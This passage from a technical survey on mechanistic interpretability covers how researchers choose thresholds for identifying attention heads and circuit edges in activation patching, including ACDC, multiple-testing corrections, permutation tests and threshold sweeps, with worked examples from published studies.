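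Some papers still use noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses noise of three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, averaged over ten draws. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies noise to a model for tabular data, where replacing one word with a similar one has no direct equivalent.

The logit difference is a common default but far from universal. Mueller and colleagues adopt it because of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, though they concede that no measure is perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also describes it as often more informative than the probability of one token. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures the change in the right answer's probability, so its scores have the same floor for harmful heads. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses the fall in log-probability, which can keep growing as the probability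 approaches zero.

Practice varies most in the direction of the patch. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, uses noising by default and offers denoising as an option. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines activation patching as inserting corrupted activations into the clean run, while *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term for inserting clean activations into the corrupted run. Readers therefore can't tell from the method's name alone whether an experiment would have missed the inputs to an AND gate or to an OR gate.

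## Setting the threshold that separates identified components from the rest

When the patched runs are finished, every component has a measured effect, and hardly any of these effects is exactly zero. A researcher who wants a list of components therefore has to choose a threshold t:

identified set = all components i with |effect(i)| ≥ t

The bars mean absolute value, so heads with effects of −0.54 and +0.54 both pass a threshold of 0.5. Raising t can only remove components from the set, so it may reduce false positives but may also miss more components that matter. No threshold avoids both errors unless every component that matters has a larger measured effect than every component that doesn't.

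### The trade-off in an invented example

Suppose a model has 144 heads and 134 of them have no effect on a behaviour. Their measured effects still scatter around zero, because the effect of a patch varies between prompts and the researcher averages over a limited number of prompts. Assume this scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.01. The other ten heads have effects of 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.015, which we treat as exact to keep the arithmetic simple.

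The expected number of false positives is 134 times the probability that noise alone reaches the threshold. At t = 0.03, three SDs above zero, that probability is 0.00135 for positive effects, so the expected number is 134 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.2. This number doubles if large negative effects count too.

| Threshold | Real heads found | Real heads missed | Expected false positives, positive effects only | Expected false positives, both directions |
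|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 3 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.03 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.015 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 21 | 43 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If only positive effects count, lowering the threshold from 0.03 to 0.02 finds one more real head and adds about 2.9 false positives, which is worthwhile if missing a head is at least three times as bad as a false positive. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.05 loses a real head and prevents only 0.18 false positives on average, which is worthwhile only if a false positive is more than five times as bad as a miss.

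A team that will test every candidate in further experiments can set a low threshold, because a false positive wastes one experiment, while the team may never return to a head it missed. A team that plans to publish the list as the mechanism, or to switch off the listed heads, has more reason to set the threshold high.

Researchers can't fill in this table in a real study. They can estimate the noise from the variation between prompts, but they can't count the misses without already knowing which components matter.

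### Fixed sizes, standard deviations and top-k lists

The simplest rule is to keep components whose effect exceeds a fixed size. Wang and colleagues used such a threshold to choose the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. After disabling the three name movers, they repeated path patching and kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and changed the logit difference by more than 2%.

A fixed effect-size threshold is easy to interpret. The intact model's logit difference is 3.56, so 2% of it is about 0.07, which changes the odds of "Mary" against "John" by about 7%. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for noise, so in the invented example, three heads that do nothing pass a threshold of 0.02.

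Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves. The cutoff also selected heads of different kinds. Before the knockout, only four of the eight heads resembled name movers in what they attended to and what they wrote to the output.

Zhang and Nanda used a cutoff of two standard deviations from the mean effect to avoid judging plots by eye. In the invented example, the mean is 0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.066, so the upper cutoff is 0.012 + 2 × 0.066 ≈ 0.143. Only four of the ten real heads exceed it.

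The cutoff is so high because the SD covers all 144 effects, including the large ones that the rule is meant to find. The noise alone has an SD of only 0.01. If the strongest head had an effect of 1.20 instead of 0.60, the cutoff would rise to 0.232 and the head at 0.15 would drop off the list, even though its own effect was unchanged. The rule also can never identify more than 36 of the 144 heads, because at most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more SDs from the mean.

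The same rule selects too many heads when none of them matters. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, about 4.6% of them, or 6.6 heads, would lie more than two SDs from the mean in either direction. A short list of heads from a two-SD rule is therefore not evidence by itself that any head matters.

The rule can fail on real data. Zhang and Nanda missed the negative name mover 11.10 when they replaced the second "John" and measured effects by probability. The mean effect was 0.003 and the SD was 0.015, so the lower cutoff was 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which was not low enough to pass the cutoff.

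A symmetrical cutoff doesn't suit this measure, because positive effects could be much larger than negative ones. The probability was 0.48 in the clean run but only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so the lowest possible effect was about −0.03. Head 11.10 removed almost three quarters of the probability in the corrupted run, but the rule required it to remove nine tenths.

Another option is to rank the components and keep the top k. This makes studies easy to compare, because every list has the same length, but the researcher decides in advance how many components matter. Wang and colleagues' main text describes the backup heads this way, as the eight heads with the highest direct influence after the knockout. On their data, the 2% rule selects the same eight heads, but on another model it might select three or thirty.

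Results from Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, suggest that a fixed k can be badly wrong even within one model and task. They gave Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, long sequences of two symbols and measured how the number of each symbol changed its preference between two answers. Their search added heads until disabling the set removed at least 85% of this influence and patching it reproduced the influence with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1, or until the set reached 12 heads. The search needed one head when all the copies of one symbol came first, and three when the symbols alternated. When all the copies of the other symbol came first, disabling even 12 heads removed less than 85% of the influence.

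Li and colleagues also derive a condition under which a top-k list from a limited sample matches the list that unlimited data would give. With n independent prompt pairs, N heads and a permitted failure probability of δ, the measured averages all lie within

η = ν · √(2 · log(2N/δ) / n)

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ν is a bound on the spread of a head's score between pairs, and for normally distributed scores it is simply their SD. If the true scores at ranks k and k + 1 differ by more than 2η in absolute size, no error of this size can make them trade places, and the top-k list is correct.

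The proof covers attribution scores, which are calculated from each head's output without patching, but the argument works for any score averaged over independent pairs. Suppose all 144 heads in the invented example had noise of ν/√n = 0.01. With δ = 0.05, η is 0.042 and the required gap is 0.083. The condition guarantees the top three heads, since the third and fourth differ by 0.10, but not the top four, since the fourth and fifth differ by only 0.05. Guaranteeing the top four would take 2.8 times as many prompts, and guaranteeing the top nine, where the gap is 0.005, would take 277 times as many. The condition is conservative, so the top k will often be correct even with a smaller gap, but the last places on the list are usually the least reliable.

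If a ranking measures the wrong thing, a larger sample won't fix it. On the IOI task in GPT-2 medium, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the heads' effects under noising and under denoising, so the two methods can produce very different top-k lists from the same prompts.

### A separate decision for every edge

All these rules measure each component in an otherwise unaltered run and apply the cutoff afterwards. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead apply a cutoff during the search. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time:

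1. It replaces the value that passes along the edge with the value from the corrupted run. All the edges it has already removed keep their corrupted values.
2. It calculates the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced network.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

The effect of removing an edge therefore depends on which edges are already gone. If two edges feed an OR gate, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the behaviour survives without it, then keeps the other because removing both would break the behaviour. Single noising patches miss both inputs. ACDC finds one of them, but the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

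The threshold also limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of the 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing the other 32,480 could in principle have produced a total divergence of up to 129. The real total will have been far smaller, but a researcher has to measure it on the finished circuit.

This run shows the trade-off in a real model. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed both negative name movers. (The ACDC paper's appendices are inconsistent on whether the nine include previous-token heads.) At τ = 0.00398, it found both negative name movers, but also many heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These extra heads may be extraneous, as Conmy and colleagues call them, but they also warn that published circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and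 lack important ones.

To compare thresholds, they calculated the share of the published circuit's edges that ACDC found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly kept, for each value of τ. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 if some threshold separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 if the method does no better than chance.

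| Task | Area with KL divergence | Area with the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 |

In the docstring task, a small model has to continue the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name. The task-specific measure is the logit difference for docstring and IOI, and the difference in probability for greater-than. When ACDC uses this probability difference, it separates the edges of the greater-than circuit from the rest no better than chance, so choosing the threshold τ more carefully would achieve little.

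A method with a good curve can still make many errors when the network has far more edges than the circuit. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges. If ACDC wrongly kept 1% of the edges outside the circuit in a graph of 32,923 edges, it would add about 320 false positives, almost a third of the circuit's size.

The docstring task also shows that the best threshold depends on the purpose:

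| Network | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The higher threshold gives a circuit very close to the published one, so it is the better choice if the published circuit is right. But on average, both circuits give higher scores to wrong variable names than to the correct one. The lower threshold reproduces the model's behaviour much better but leaves 224 more edges to explain. It also recovers head 1.2, a supporting head that the discoverers of the published circuit had described and the higher threshold missed.

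Where no published circuit exists, researchers must choose τ by other criteria. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a procedure for Pythia models. For each model, the researchers discarded every threshold for which another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. They then kept only thresholds whose circuits had a divergence below 0.5, at least 80% of the model's accuracy and a size within an expected range, and picked one of these by hand. This is more transparent than an unexplained τ, but the expected range partly determines the circuit's size, so that size can't count as a discovery about the model.

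### Cutoffs from a null distribution

A threshold can also come from a null distribution, which is the spread of effects expected if the components had no real effect of the kind being tested. A component's p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of an effect at least as large as the measured one. In the invented example, where the noise has an SD of 0.01, the head with an effect of 0.03 has a one-sided p-value of 0.00135.

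A cutoff of p ≤ 0.05 is common for a single test, but a patching study runs one test for each component. If none of the 144 heads in the example had any effect, an average of 7.2 would still pass, and with independent noise the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps that chance to at most 5%. In the example, a head must then have a p-value below 0.00035, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.034, and seven of the ten heads with real effects pass.

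That is stricter than necessary for a researcher who can tolerate a few errors in a long list. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the identified components. With m components and a permitted rate of q, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each component.
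2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value at rank k with k/m × q.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and identify the components at ranks 1 to k.

The next table applies this to the example with q = 0.05, assuming the p-values of the 134 heads without an effect fall at their expected positions.

| Rank | Head | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
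|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Effect of 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 0.0024 | Yes |
| 8 | Effect of 0.03 | 0.0013 | 0.0028 | Yes |
| 9 | No effect | 0.0074 | 0.0031 | No |
| 10 | No effect | 0.0148 | 0.0035 | No |
| 11 | No effect | 0.0222 | 0.0038 | No |
| 12 | Effect of 0.02 | 0.0228 | 0.0042 | No |

No later rank passes, so the procedure identifies eight real heads. In about a third of repeated experiments, at least one of the 134 other heads would, by chance, have a p-value low enough to be included. The head with a p-value of 0.02 is excluded because several heads without any effect have p-values just as low.

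The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some forms of positive dependence. The effects of different heads come from the same prompts and influence one another, so a researcher can't assume either condition. A stricter version of the procedure keeps the guarantee under any form of dependence. It divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.55 for 144 heads, and identifies seven heads in the example.

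The normal distribution in the example is also an assumption. A permutation test avoids it by building the null distribution from the data. Suppose a researcher has measured a head's effect on each of 100 prompt pairs. If the patch had no systematic effect and its results were symmetrical around zero, each result would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. The researcher randomly keeps or flips each sign, averages the results, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average.

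Sign flips can also yield one cutoff for all heads. In each repetition, the researcher flips the signs of the results for the same prompts in every head, divides each head's average by its standard error (the estimated SD of that average), and records the largest absolute value. The cutoff is the value that only 5% of repetitions exceed. With 144 independent heads, it would be about 3.6 standard errors. Using the same prompts for every head preserves the dependence between heads, so this method doesn't assume that they are independent.

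The number of permutations limits how small a p-value can get. For 32,923 edges, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.0000015, and a researcher would need at least 658,000 sign flips per edge to reach it.

What such a test can establish depends on what the researcher shuffles:

| What the researcher randomises | What the result can test |
|---|---|
| The signs of one component's effects | Whether its average effect on this kind of prompt differs from zero |
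| The prompts that supply the activations | Whether the specific content of the activation matters, or any replacement would do |
| The components in the set | Whether the chosen set does better than a random set of the same size |
| The model's weights | Whether the search finds a circuit even in a network that never learned the task |

Li and colleagues compared the heads they identified with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. For one order of the symbols, they identified a single head. Disabling it removed 91% of the influence they were tracing, compared with 2% for the random sets. This is strong evidence that the head has a special role, though the same comparison wouldn't test each head in a larger set. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small network and found that some alternatives to ACDC could still build circuits that appeared to work, which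 suggests that those methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

Shuffling the names of the heads does not help, because it leaves the list of 144 effects, and any cutoff based on it, unchanged. A permutation test also cannot show that a head does the job a researcher attributes to it, or that the head would matter on a different kind of prompt. If a corruption method damages the network in the same way on every prompt, the resulting effect will also be highly significant.

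### Significant effects that are too small to matter

In patching, a significance test can also flag heads whose effects are too small to matter. The effect on a single prompt pair has no sampling error, so any nonzero value is real, however small. Patching almost any head changes the logits a little, so few heads will have an average effect of exactly zero, and the 134 heads in the invented example are an idealisation.

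Suppose patching a head closes an average of 0.002 (0.2%) of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, which is too large to distinguish the effect from zero. With 40,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0005, so the effect is four standard errors from zero and highly significant, even though the head is no more important than before. With enough prompts, a test against zero would identify nearly every component in the network.

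A researcher should therefore also choose a minimum effect size and check whether the data show that the true effect exceeds it, for example by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01. A head measured at 0.05 has a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.070 and passes. A head measured at 0.03 has an interval from 0.010 to 0.050 and fails, although it differs significantly from zero. With four times as many prompts, its interval would shrink to between 0.0202 and 0.0398, and it would just pass. Under this rule, more data makes it easier to tell which effects exceed 0.02 without reducing the effect size required. Statistics can't determine the minimum itself, which depends on the researcher's judgement of how large an effect must be to matter.

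### Signed scores, bootstrap filters and fixed budgets

Ranking components by absolute effect includes those that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers, so it suits an explanation of everything the model does on a task. Ranking by signed effect leaves harmful components out, which suits a search for the parts that produce the right answer. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold when it optimised the logit difference, because removing them improves that measure.

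The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. If a head raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero, but the average of its absolute effects is not. The top-k method that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC averages absolute values, so it can find such a head. But averaging absolute values also stops noise from cancelling out. If effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, a head with no average effect scores about 0.08 however many prompts the researcher adds, while a head with an average effect of 0.05 scores about 0.09.

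Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examined these selection choices in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry to a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB. They scored edges with an existing method, a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input, but changed how the circuit is built from those scores. For the benchmark's first goal, finding circuits that perform the task as well as possible, they ranked edges by signed score. For its second goal, finding circuits that behave as much like the full model as possible, they ranked edges by absolute score.

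Their first change was a filter for unstable edges. When they scored the edges of GPT-2 on ten samples of IOI prompts, 9.1% of the edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. To remove such edges, they used bootstrapping, drawing ten new sets of prompts from the original set with replacement and scoring every edge on each. They kept an edge only if its entire confidence interval lay beyond a fixed limit on one side, much like the minimum-size test above.

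The interval in Nikankin and colleagues' formula is too narrow for its 95% label. The SD of an edge's scores across bootstrap sets already estimates the uncertainty of its average, but the formula divides it by the square root of the number of sets. With ten sets, this makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, so it is roughly a 46% interval. If the limit were zero, more than half of the edges with no average effect would pass. Drawing more sets would narrow the interval further without adding any new prompts. The filter can still remove the most erratic edges, but it lets through more false positives than a correct 95% interval would.

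The second change combined the two rankings. Nikankin and colleagues worried that ranking by absolute score could fill a circuit with harmful edges, so they reserved part of the budget for helpful ones. With a budget of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the procedure takes the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 edges with the largest absolute scores from the rest.

The third replaced the benchmark's way of assembling a circuit. Its greedy algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the best edge that leads into the circuit so far. This can be short-sighted. Suppose there is room for two edges, and the input can reach the output through either A or B:

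| Route | Score of the edge into the output | Score of the edge from the input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Through B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The greedy algorithm takes the edge from B to the output because 0.50 is higher than 0.05, and then completes that route for a total of 0.60. Integer linear programming optimizes the circuit as a whole. It gives each edge a variable that is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. It then finds the combination with the highest total score that stays within the budget and leaves no component without a connection. Here it would choose the route through A.

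On the test data, integer programming with the bootstrap filter beat the greedy baseline in four of six combinations of model and task when the goal was performance. With the reserved share of positive edges, it also beat the baseline in four of six when the goal was to match the full model, but three of those four gains were below 2%, and one of the losses was about 15%. Nikankin and colleagues' claim of improvements "across almost all models and tasks" overstates these results.

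On the validation data, the bootstrap filter alone improved all six results for performance but worsened four of the six for matching the full model. In one of those four, Qwen-2.5 on the IOI task, the error rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than those the greedy algorithm found, but they were not much more faithful to the model. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance, and that a better selection rule can't correct this.

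## Testing whether the identified set depends on the threshold

Two researchers with identical measurements can publish different lists of components because they chose different thresholds. A threshold sweep repeats the selection over a range of thresholds and shows which components and conclusions depend on that choice.

### The procedure

If a study patches each component separately, the sweep needs no further runs of the network until the last step:

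1. Fix the prompts, the direction of the patch and the measure, and calculate every component's effect once.
2. Write down the study's conclusion and the result that would count against it.
3. Choose thresholds from about the level of the noise up to the largest effect. Effects often differ by a factor of 50 or more, so equal ratios between thresholds work better than equal steps.
4. At each threshold, record the size of the set and whether the conclusion holds.
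5. Record each component's entry point, the highest threshold at which it counts as identified. If the rule uses absolute effects, this is simply the component's absolute effect.
6. Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

In Munigety's rerun of the IOI search, a threshold of 0.4 would identify only one of the three name movers, along with head 10.7, which works against them. Finding all three requires a threshold of 0.11 or lower.

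The conclusion needs its own record because it may be more or less stable than the set. Take the invented model with 144 heads, ten of which have real effects. Suppose the heads with effects of 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10 are in late layers and the other six are in early layers. Ignoring false positives, the sweep looks like this:

| Threshold | Heads identified | Share of these heads in late layers | Late layers' share of the summed effects |
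|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 75% | 89% |
| 0.08 | 6 | 67% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 57% | 83% |
| 0.03 | 8 | 50% | 81% |
| 0.015 | 10 | 40% | 80% |

The claim that most of the heads are in late layers fails at a threshold of 0.03. The claim that late heads have most of the measured effect holds at every threshold tested, because the heads added at the lowest thresholds contribute little to the total. That total is only a rough measure, since the effects of separate patches need not add up. A researcher who reported only the set at 0.15 would have no reason to prefer the second claim.

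Retesting on new prompts helps remove heads that passed by luck. About three of the 134 heads without an effect reach a threshold of 0.02 in the positive direction. Each has the same 2.3% chance of doing so again on new prompts, so requiring heads to pass twice leaves 0.07 false positives on average. This requirement can also remove real heads, since a head with a true effect of 0.02 and the same noise passes each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time.

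### Gaps and smooth declines

Suppose the three largest effects in a study are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and the next is 0.04. Any threshold above 0.04 and up to 0.50 identifies the same three components, so the researcher's choice within this twelvefold range doesn't affect the result.

When the effects decline smoothly, no wide range of thresholds gives the same set. In the invented example, neighbouring effects never differ by more than a factor of 1.7, so changing the threshold by more than that always alters the set. The measurements can still be good. Many components may contribute to the behaviour in varying degrees, and then the ranked effects describe the result better than a list with a sharp boundary.

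Cutting at the largest gap is not fully objective, because which gap is largest depends on how gaps are measured. In the example, the largest absolute gap is between 0.60 and 0.40, and cutting there would leave a single head. The largest relative gaps come after the third head and after the seventh. A gap must also be large compared with the sampling error, or it may disappear on new prompts.

Even a wide and reliable gap does not rule out components that the experiment could not detect. For example, the inputs to an OR gate have no effect under noising, so they lie below every gap.

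### Nested sets and the Jaccard index

When a researcher applies different thresholds to one ranking, each higher threshold gives a subset of the set below it. The sets are nested, like Russian dolls, and this determines how similar they are. The Jaccard index is the number of components that two sets share divided by the number in either. For nested sets, the shared components are the whole of the smaller set, and the components in either are the whole of the larger set:

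Jaccard index = size of the smaller set / size of the larger set

In the invented example, a threshold of 0.15 identifies four real heads and a threshold of 0.03 identifies eight, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5, ignoring false positives. It is below 1 only because the lower threshold adds four heads to the original four. Any ranking, even a random one, would give 0.5 if the two thresholds selected four and eight heads.

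The same applies to methods that don't use patching. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by their gradients and defines a circuit of size K as the first K entries. Any two circuits from one such ranking are nested, however good or bad the ranking is.

A more useful test is to look at which components enter the set as the threshold falls. Sarkar and Deka (2026) did this in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-70m. They scored the features by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, and compared the highest-scoring ones with 56 features that an earlier study had identified for subject–verb agreement.

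| Share of features kept | Features kept | Found among the 56 | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 328 | 24 | 304 |
| Top 2% | 656 | 43 | 613 |
| Top 5% | 1,639 | 55 | 1,584 |

Going from 1% to 2% added 19 reference features and 309 others. Going from 2% to 5% added 12 reference features and 971 others, so a much smaller share of the additions were reference features. The Jaccard index between the smallest and largest sets is 0.20, which shows none of this. Sarkar and Deka also found that the sweep has a natural end, because at 8% the threshold had already fallen to zero and selected all 32,768 features.

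Because of nesting, a set can be mistaken for a finding about stability. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) gives each edge in an attribution graph a stability score, the share of pruning settings under which the edge survives. Attribution graphs describe a model's computation on one prompt as connections between features. The edge weights are direct effects calculated in a simpler replacement model, so the scores don't come from exact patching.

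In one analysis using three settings, 2.5% of the edges survived every setting and 73% survived fewer than half. These percentages may depend on which settings were chosen, so they don't necessarily show that most edges are artefacts of the threshold. The core of 625 edges that survived every setting matches one that Parekh elsewhere describes as the product of nested settings. If the settings were nested, the core is the tightest set, and 2.5% is its size relative to the loosest set of about 25,000 edges. The 73% are the edges that only the loosest setting kept. A looser fourth setting would have lowered the 2.5% without changing the core.

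To address this problem, Parekh proposes combining the sets found under nine threshold settings into a core. The pruning method has separate thresholds for features and edges, so a setting can tighten one while loosening the other. The average Jaccard index between pairs of sets was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The core matched one of the nine sets on only 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma and on none of 20 for Llama, so combining the settings usually produced a set that no single setting gave.

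The paper also uses a five-by-five grid of threshold settings, which may not avoid the problem. If tightening either threshold can only remove edges, any edge found with both thresholds at their tightest is also found at every other setting. The edges found at all 25 settings are then the same as those found at the tightest one.

### When a higher threshold adds components

Step-by-step pruning need not give nested sets, because each removal changes the conditions for the next test. Suppose ACDC tests edge A and then edge B, which can partly replace each other. Removing only A raises the KL divergence from the full model by 0.02, removing only B raises it by 0.005, and removing both raises it by 0.52.

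| Threshold τ | Test of A | Test of B | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Rise of 0.02: keep | A is present, rise of 0.005: remove | A |
| 0.05 | Rise of 0.02: remove | A is gone, rise of 0.50: keep | B |

Both thresholds give a set of one edge, but the Jaccard index is 0. Removing A at the higher threshold made B indispensable. For ACDC, the index can therefore show a difference between sets that their sizes don't, and a researcher should save the full list of edges at every threshold. The sweep also takes a lot of compute, because each threshold requires a new search.

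Sets can also fail to nest when the rule has two cutoffs. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (*CRAFT*, 2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. A misleading sentence can make such a model abandon a correct diagnosis. They first located the relevant layers by exact patching, inserting states from a run without the misleading sentence into a run with it. They then scored each head in those layers by suppressing its output almost to zero, rather than patching it. They selected a head if suppressing it weakened the preference for the wrong answer by more than one cutoff and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than another.

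Lowering the first cutoff or raising the second can only add heads to the identified set. If a researcher loosens one cutoff and tightens the other, the set may gain some heads and lose others. A sweep therefore needs to test combinations of the two cutoffs.

Zhu and colleagues don't report such a grid, but they do compare selection rules using sets of equal size. One set contains the heads with the largest effect on the error, one contains those that do the least damage, and one satisfies both conditions. Before any intervention, Hulu-Med 4B followed the misleading text in 44.6% of cases and InternVL3.5 4B in 21.7%.

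| Model and number of heads | Basis for selection | Follows the misleading text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, 6 heads | Effect on the error | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Hulu-Med 4B, 6 heads | Little damage | 44.4% | 1.3% |
| Hulu-Med 4B, 6 heads | Both | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, 10 heads | Effect on the error | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, 10 heads | Little damage | 7.4% | 2.3% |
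| InternVL3.5 4B, 10 heads | Both | 7.4% | 0.0% |

On Hulu-Med, choosing heads without regard to damage corrected more errors and broke more correct answers, as expected. On InternVL, it corrected fewer errors and still broke more correct answers. A researcher therefore can't assume that loosening the limit on damage will correct more errors. The heads' individual scores also don't predict their combined effect well. The ten InternVL heads chosen because each did little damage alone turned 2.3% of the correct answers wrong when suppressed together.

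### A conclusion that outlasts the set

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether language models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. The task is to copy from a sequence of unrelated words. The model receives five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers created the corrupted prompt by replacing the repeated words with random ones.

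They ran ACDC, which uses exact patching, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four, and repeated each search on three samples of sequences, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands contained different edges, which might suggest a separate mechanism for each band. To test this, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should mainly help with words from their own band. The researchers measured this by transfer efficiency:

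transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. The edges that appeared specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

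They then repeated the analysis with the next higher and next lower thresholds on their grid. Circuit size changed by a factor of about 2 to 3. Membership therefore changed a lot, because two sets whose sizes differ by a factor of 2 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.5. Transfer efficiency changed by at most 5.5 percentage points, and the conclusion that the edges are mostly not specialised still held.

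This check covers a small part of the possible range. The grid had 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. The researchers searched the whole grid only on the mixed words, to choose a threshold, and checked the robustness of transfer at just the two neighbouring thresholds. Computing time was one reason, since the full set of searches took about 736 GPU hours.

Repeated searches at one threshold also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another sample from their band as on their own sample. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict common core and the full circuit, except in the smallest model, where the researchers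 considered the estimate too unstable. A list of these recurring edges is therefore a better summary than any single circuit.

The researchers also checked that their test could detect specialisation. They trained small transformers to copy a word or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, separate experiments had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the test found differences in both the circuits and their function.

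Comparing conditions at a single threshold is risky because the same τ can produce circuits of different sizes. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry, which could look like specialisation, to a difference in circuit size. At the same τ, the circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2% of the model's edges, and those for the most common words contained 2.5%. A threshold sweep could test this explanation by comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges.

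Each circuit also beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. With 100 comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test is easy to pass because the random sets didn't have to form connected routes. In the largest model, a circuit contains about 2.8% of the edges on average, so a random set of that size has less than a 0.1% chance of containing any given two-edge route. The comparison also doesn't test each edge separately.

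The way each set is tested can also hide how much it depends on the threshold. The researchers compared two ways of running the common core. Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models when they kept only the selected edges, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second test could therefore make a circuit look nearly complete even if the threshold had removed too many edges.

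### A conclusion that fails at loose thresholds

Sarkar and Deka also examined whether larger sparse autoencoders find more features that affect the output. They used dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They again scored features by attribution patching, and set the threshold so that 2% of the smallest dictionary, or 328 features, passed. At the same threshold, 1,427 features in the largest dictionary passed, 4.35 times as many. Excluding features that were very rarely or never active, the largest dictionary had 15.6 times as many features as the smallest. They concluded that a larger dictionary adds active features much faster than causally important ones.

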